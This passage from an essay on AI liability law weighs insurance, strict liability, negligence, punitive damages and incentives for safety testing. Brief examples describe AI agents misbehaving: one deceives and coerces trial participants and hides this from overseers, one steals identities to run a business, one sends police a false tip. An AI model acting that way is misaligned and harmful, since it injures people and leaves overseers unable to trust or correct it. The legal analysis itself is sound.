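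Trout, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, reports that some major insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies, while AIUC and other start-ups compete to insure them. A company can learn from an exclusion that it has a risk to manage, but it gets no help in managing it, and victims must rely on the company's own assets for compensation. Many exclusions need government approval, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly so that businesses know who bears the risk.

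### Insuring catastrophes

Trout thinks insurers could help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties. A developer already has other reasons to avoid small harms and harms to customers, such as keeping those customers. Those reasons are weaker for a rare disaster that hurts strangers. Developers are also racing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. A company worth $20 billion that might cause a $100 billion loss has little reason to insure against the last $80 billion, which would fall on other people.

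For the same reason, Trout doesn't expect this kind of insurance to appear by itself and proposes that the law require it. Trout prefers a narrow mandate to a broad one that accepts thin cover from any insurer. The narrow mandate would apply to a few major developers, concentrate on the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owns, since it would then be paying itself. Trout thinks the scheme would work best if liability did not depend on fault.

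Brundage and colleagues, including Trout, instead expect insurance to be most useful for the everyday risks of using AI, and less so for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Both views have some merit. Everyday risks are easier to price, but developers already have reasons to control them. The need is greater for catastrophes, but without a claims record an insurer could hardly price them accurately. It would have to influence developers mostly by inspecting them and refusing to cover those that fell short, so the quality of its standard would depend on the quality of its audits.

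A mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, might be well placed to do this. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, 2026) proposes one for frontier developers. Dattani also works for AIUC. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The paper contrasts this with lawsuits, most of which end in settlements that lawyers draft without any expert investigation of what went wrong.

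Each member would have to help pay for the others' accidents, so a developer that noticed a rival cutting corners on containment would have a financial reason to object. It would also understand the problem better than an ordinary insurer. But the members are competitors with secrets to protect. They might treat each other leniently in the hope of the same treatment, or set rules that a new company could not afford to meet. Independent inspectors would reduce both risks, but they would need access that only the higher audit levels provide.

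### Losses too large for insurers

A mutual could pay out only what its members can fund, and the worst losses may exceed what any insurer can pay. Anthropic warned about this in the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that the company said a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic kept the warning in the amended prospectus of 10 November, which the Platkin LLP complaint against the AI companies cites.

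Companies list nearly every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. The warning in Anthropic's filing is therefore not an estimate of how likely or how large a catastrophe would be. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the company's insurance did not fully cover a more ordinary loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some losses without any upper limit. The $10 billion disaster in the earlier examples would be more than six times that settlement.

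Insurers can still cover perhaps the first few hundred million dollars of a loss and demand inspections in return. Above that, the developer pays until its assets run out, and the rest falls on the victims or on taxpayers. Trout points out that a developer that expects a government rescue has even less reason to prevent the loss.

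## The dispute over which liability rule suits immature testing

Audits, certificates and insurance all operate alongside some rule about when a developer has to pay for harm. Legal scholars mostly agree that safety testing is immature, but they disagree about what that rule should be. Some conclude that developers should pay for all the harm they cause, because no test can show that they removed the danger. Others want courts to keep asking whether the developer took reasonable care, some would wait for the field to settle, and some think that lawsuits alone are not enough.

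### Paying for risk that nobody can remove

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues for strict liability from three premises:

1. Courts applying negligence ask narrow questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done.
2. In AI cases they will therefore ask whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system at all.
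3. Those techniques leave a serious risk that nobody yet knows how to remove.

If all three are true, a developer that takes every customary precaution pays nothing for the remaining harm and has little reason to invent better ones. Under strict liability it would pay for that harm, so it would gain from any affordable way of reducing the risk, including methods unknown to the courts. Weil, like Trout on insurance, thinks this matters most for harm to strangers.

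Ramakrishnan disputes the first two premises. In 2014 a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company can breach its duty simply by selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. A court could likewise decide that a developer should not have released a model. People who tolerate a driver taking the scenic route are unlikely to be as tolerant of a company that released a model knowing it might do something terrible. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider only what a reasonably careful person would have done, so they could consider whether the developer should have released the model at all.

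Courts can probably ask more than Weil expects. But a frontier model is not much like that drug, because millions of people find it useful. A jury that weighs those benefits may well call the release reasonable even though the model will hurt some strangers. Those strangers then get no compensation, which is what Weil objects to.

*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) relies on the third premise alone. Blasting with dynamite is subject to strict liability because debris may land somewhere unexpected however careful the crew is. Porcaro argues that advanced AI is similar because models are getting better at breaking into computers and their guardrails are bound to be imperfect. The paper concludes that courts should treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, another name for an abnormally dangerous one. Juries would then no longer have to decipher cutting-edge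 research to decide what careful testing looks like. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) reaches the same conclusion from the immaturity of testing, since AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

Porcaro's main example, OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, fits the argument badly. By Porcaro's own account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. A negligence rule can address missing precautions like these. A break-in by a closely watched agent in a well-built test environment would be a much better example.

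The doctrine also faces legal obstacles. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, not financial loss or stolen data. Ramakrishnan adds that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Under the 2010 restatement, an activity in common use can't qualify. Few companies can train a frontier model today, but models with dangerous abilities may become common.

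A legislature could ignore these obstacles, but it would have to specify which models the rule covers. Ramakrishnan compares the abilities to attack critical infrastructure, to find flaws in sophisticated code, and to find flaws in simple code. The important difference is how much harm each is likely to lead to. Measuring that would require capability evaluations, so a strict rule limited to dangerous abilities would raise some of the same questions it was meant to avoid.

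### Punitive damages after a near miss

Strict liability does little to deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt them. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more.

In Weil's example, a company has an AI agent run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The agent struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the agent carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion:

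0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each participant would receive an extra $20 million in punitive damages, totaling the $2 billion. The developer would then have paid for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages it could never have covered.

Under existing law, courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims could rarely prove here. Courts also dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual loss, and this one is 200 times the loss. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

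The estimate of 0.2 per cent is harder to establish. The right award would be $200 million if the true figure were 0.02 per cent and $20 billion if it were 2 per cent, and a jury could not determine which is correct from any existing test. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed. That gives the jury a real advantage over a regulator who has to decide before release, but its estimate is still a guess, and regulators seldom have to attach a dollar figure to theirs.

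The award also has to allow for releases that never produce a near miss. If only one dangerous release in ten leads to a successful lawsuit of this kind, a developer that expects to pay $2 billion in that case would pay $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it creates. To make up the difference, the award would have to be $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer after all. Weil grants in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the scheme fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to be preceded by a near miss.

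### The case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's first argument for negligence is that a developer of a general-purpose model captures only part of the good the model does, while strict liability would make the developer pay for all of the harm. The developer would then withhold some features that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should use a rule that lets them take account of benefits to everyone.

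A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make a developer pay damages if a complete beginner learned programming from its model and used those skills to steal cryptocurrency from someone's wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to be liable merely because the model taught programming well.

The same problem affects small decisions about what a chatbot will answer. Say that its advice on safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine is worth $10 million a year to the public, earns the developer $2 million, and leads to $3 million of harm. Under strict liability, the developer loses $1 million by answering, so it makes the chatbot refuse. The public then loses a service worth $7 million more than the harm it does. Under negligence, a court could find it reasonable to answer, in which case the people harmed would bear the $3 million loss for everyone else's benefit.

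Weil would keep strict liability and subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change the decision. A developer that received a $5 million grant would keep it whether or not the chatbot answered, and would still be $1 million better off if the chatbot refused. Only a subsidy tied to those particular answers would help, and governments are unlikely to run thousands of such subsidies. This objection seems right for individual features, but it is less persuasive as a warning about AI development in general, because Weil expects strong incentives to invest even if developers pay for all their risks.

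There is little evidence on how much liability suppresses useful products. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, which some makers probably stopped producing because of lawsuits until Congress limited their liability. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) adds rocket launches, mobile phone towers and most software as technologies that developed with limited exposure to liability. But legislatures tend to protect technologies they already consider valuable, so these examples don't show how much of the success was due to the protection.

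The argument from benefits is strongest when a person misuses the model. When an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, the two sides' rules are more alike than their labels suggest. Weil helped design a 2025 Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases such as one in which an agent is told to start a profitable internet business and decides to steal people's identities. Victims who were not users would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay, however careful it had been. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the same victims would also reach a jury, but the developer could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care. In practice, the two sides disagree only about who pays when a careful developer's agent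 causes such harm, and good tests would help the developer only under Ramakrishnan's version.

### Disasters that would bankrupt the developer

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a company more reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for. One of Ramakrishnan's examples has a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster that would cost $200 billion. Without extra precautions, the chance of the disaster is 2 per cent. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and under strict liability it can never lose more than its $5 billion:

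| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected total cost under strict liability | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A purely self-interested developer would choose the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is far better for everyone else. Under a negligence rule, it would spend $50 million on the advanced programme if it expected a court to accept that as reasonable care, because escaping liability would save it $10 million overall.

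However, the example supports negligence less than Ramakrishnan suggests. A court applying the Hand formula correctly would demand the comprehensive programme, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If the developer knew that, it would go back to the basic programme, because even complete protection from liability would not be worth $200 million to a company that otherwise expects to lose $60 million. Negligence therefore improves the outcome in this example only if the court demands less than the formula requires. The court would also have to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent risk, which present tests cannot do for a disaster that has never happened.

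Ramakrishnan's more practical argument is that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following the best testing practices will give them some protection. Lawyers can't say this under strict liability, so people who care less about the risk may get their way. Weil's full proposal, however, adds punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, so the developer would pay for some of the risk before any disaster. The insolvency argument is therefore a good objection to strict liability by itself, but a weaker one to Weil's full proposal.

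### Waiting for the field to settle

*We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the law scholar Kevin Frazier, starts from the same immaturity and urges caution about liability in general. Norms for careful AI development are still forming, judges and state officials often lack the expertise to apply them, and there are too few qualified auditors to help. More than 1,000 AI bills were under consideration, most of them in the states, and companies might face dozens of different rules. Only large companies could afford the lawyers this would require. Frazier concludes that it may be premature to make tort law a primary way to regulate AI, and that Congress should stop the states from creating a patchwork of laws.

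The premises are mostly sound, but they don't all support the conclusion. A shortage of expertise makes it hard for a court to judge whether a developer tested well enough. Plain strict liability doesn't require that judgment, which is why Porcaro treats the same shortage as a reason for strict liability. The shortage Frazier describes is a stronger argument against negligence and against punitive damages for near misses, where juries would need a great deal of expertise, than against strict liability.

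Waiting would not keep these cases out of court either. Tort law applies to new technologies automatically, so people injured by an AI system can sue whether or not a legislature has acted. Frazier concedes that without clear federal rules, lawsuits will probably be the default. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen suits against OpenAI by August 2026, and one plaintiffs' lawyer, Ryan Clarkson, argued that existing consumer protection and product liability law could meet much of the need. Courts will have to decide what counts as careful testing in some of these cases, whether or not they are ready to.

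When Frazier wrote, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, which the Senate removed in July 2025. Weil objected that the moratorium would have replaced the states' efforts with nothing. He answers the concern about a patchwork of state laws by arguing that strict liability has no compliance requirements that could differ between states. That is true of the testing a company must do, but the company could still owe damages in Rhode Island for an accident that would cost it nothing in a neighboring state.

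### Strict liability and open models

Strict liability gained support in autumn 2026 after a series of incidents with AI agents. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

An incident in Kahn's account shows a limit of strict liability. An Anthropic agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the police never investigated the tip. Strict liability would have cost Anthropic nothing because nobody suffered damage, even though the incident was a useful warning.

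Ramakrishnan illustrates the worry about customers' businesses with an example. A university carelessly trains a developer's model further to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. If the developer had to pay for the university's mistake, it might stop supplying universities and offer the diagnostic service itself so that it could control the testing. Patients might be safer, but fewer independent companies and institutions would build on these models.

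Developers capture the smallest share of a model's benefits when the model is open. A company that publishes a model's weights for free earns nothing directly from most of the people who use them, and it can't monitor or stop those users. Outside researchers can study how the model works, and defenders can use its hacking abilities to find and repair security holes. Under strict liability, the company would pay for harm from misuse while receiving little of the benefit, so it might well stop publishing weights.

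Strict liability could also have the opposite effect and encourage riskier releases. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs, which victims of a cyberattack could use to prove that the attacker relied on the model. If the company publishes the weights instead, it has no such record of how they are used. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives a developer a reason to publish, the riskier choice, under either rule, but only under negligence does it also risk a finding that publishing was careless. Nobody has measured whether this effect is larger than the discouragement.

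Some scholars reject special treatment for open models. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that such treatment resembles the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, would hold open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) consider the choice between "open" and "closed" a dangerous oversimplification. A developer can, for instance, give the weights to vetted researchers and let everyone else use a hosted version. A court applying negligence could ask whether that compromise was available, but a court applying strict liability would not need to.

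No liability rule covers every effect of publishing a model. Weil describes how an open release could help lagging companies catch up, causing the leaders to rush and one of them to release something that hurts people. No court would make the original publisher pay for that harm, and Weil accepts that some direct regulation of open models may be justified. Judgments may also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer with few assets in the victim's country.

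### Why a developer might prefer not to look

In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged. They are now emerging, and in the 2026 article Ramakrishnan concludes that developers also need oversight before release.

Society depends on developers to find out what their own models can do, since they employ most of the experts. But test records can help victims prove both that a model caused their injury and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, expect AI litigants to have a "historic paper trail" to draw on. Companies that expect lawsuits therefore have a reason not to run a test that might reveal a danger, or not to record the result.

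Good records can also prove that a company was careful, so the effect could go either way. An example shows when a developer is better off not testing. A flaw would cause $100 million of damage and cost $40 million to fix. Victims have a 90 per cent chance of proving that the model was responsible if they have the developer's test results, and a 30 per cent chance if they don't. The table shows the developer's expected costs if the flaw exists, excluding the cost of the test.

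| Rule | Does not look | Finds and fixes it | Finds it and does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, harm hard to trace | $30 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Strict liability, harm easy to trace | $90 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Triple damages for not looking, harm hard to trace | $90 million | $40 million | $90 million |
| Test results barred from court, harm hard to trace | $30 million | $40 million | $30 million |

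Strict liability removes the incentive not to test only when victims can trace the harm without the developer's help. In the second row, for example, logs from a hosted service might give them a 90 per cent chance of doing so. Negligence works less well in that situation if juries are lenient about missing tests. If there is a 40 per cent chance that the jury calls the omission careless, not testing has an expected cost of $36 million, slightly less than the fix. When harm is hard to trace, the developer is better off not testing even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan adds that evidence that a company knew of the danger would still increase punitive damages and jury awards for pain and suffering, so strict liability is at most a partial solution.

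If testing is mandatory, a developer can't choose not to look for flaws, and its best option is then to fix any flaw it finds. But a weak test may satisfy such a law, as it can under California's SB 53. Mandatory testing works only if someone competent and independent checks how thoroughly the company tested, which is a large part of why Ramakrishnan wants outside experts or officials to have the power to do so.

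Legislatures could also increase liability for developers that fail to investigate risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone and either failed to discover and disclose the incident or had hired no independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. If a developer had hired no such experts before a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for the harm. Tripling damages for failing to investigate is a similar penalty, and in the example it leads the developer to investigate. Ramakrishnan doubts that such penalties would be enough, especially for harms large enough to bankrupt a company. A developer already facing ruin might even take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

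Protecting disclosures can backfire. If courts could never see the test results, the developer would lose nothing by testing, but it could leave the flaw in place, because doing nothing costs $30 million and the fix costs $40 million. Victims would also lose some of their best evidence. A narrower protection would work better. A developer that promptly reported and fixed a flaw could be exempt from punitive damages for having known about it, while its victims could still use the results to claim compensation.

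None of these measures rewards a developer for inventing better tests. Weil describes safety research as a public good, since rivals can copy a useful method for free, and suggests prizes and subsidies. A negligence rule slightly weakens the incentive to invent tests, because a company that invents a demanding one may help raise the standard by which a court later judges it.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to treating it as an argument against regulation. Weil argues that regulators would face the same uncertainty as juries, but earlier and with less information, and that nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable model safe. This is a serious objection to a licensing office that has to declare a model safe. It is much weaker against officials who check whether a company has searched properly for failures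 and reported what it found, because they can do that without knowing the model's true failure rate.

### How much each position depends on good tests

| Position | Who relies on the tests | What happens if they are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for ordinary losses | The developer and its insurer | Victims who can prove causation still receive compensation, but the developer may buy the wrong precautions |
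| Strict liability for dangerous abilities only | Whoever decides which models count | The dispute moves from the developer's care to the model's abilities |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The jury | Awards may be wrong by a factor of ten or more |
| Negligence | The jury, for both care and causation | Some careless developers escape and some careful ones pay |
| Waiting for federal rules | Courts in the meantime | Existing law continues, with the same problems as negligence |
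| Checks on whether developers looked for risks | Auditors or officials | They can still catch a company that barely looked, but may miss what nobody knows how to test |
| Approval before release | Officials | They may block safe models or approve dangerous ones |

Courts need the least understanding of AI tests when they apply plain strict liability to ordinary losses. But Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophe, and strict liability has little effect on catastrophic risk without near-miss damages or compulsory insurance. Both require someone to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and present tests are least useful for that task.
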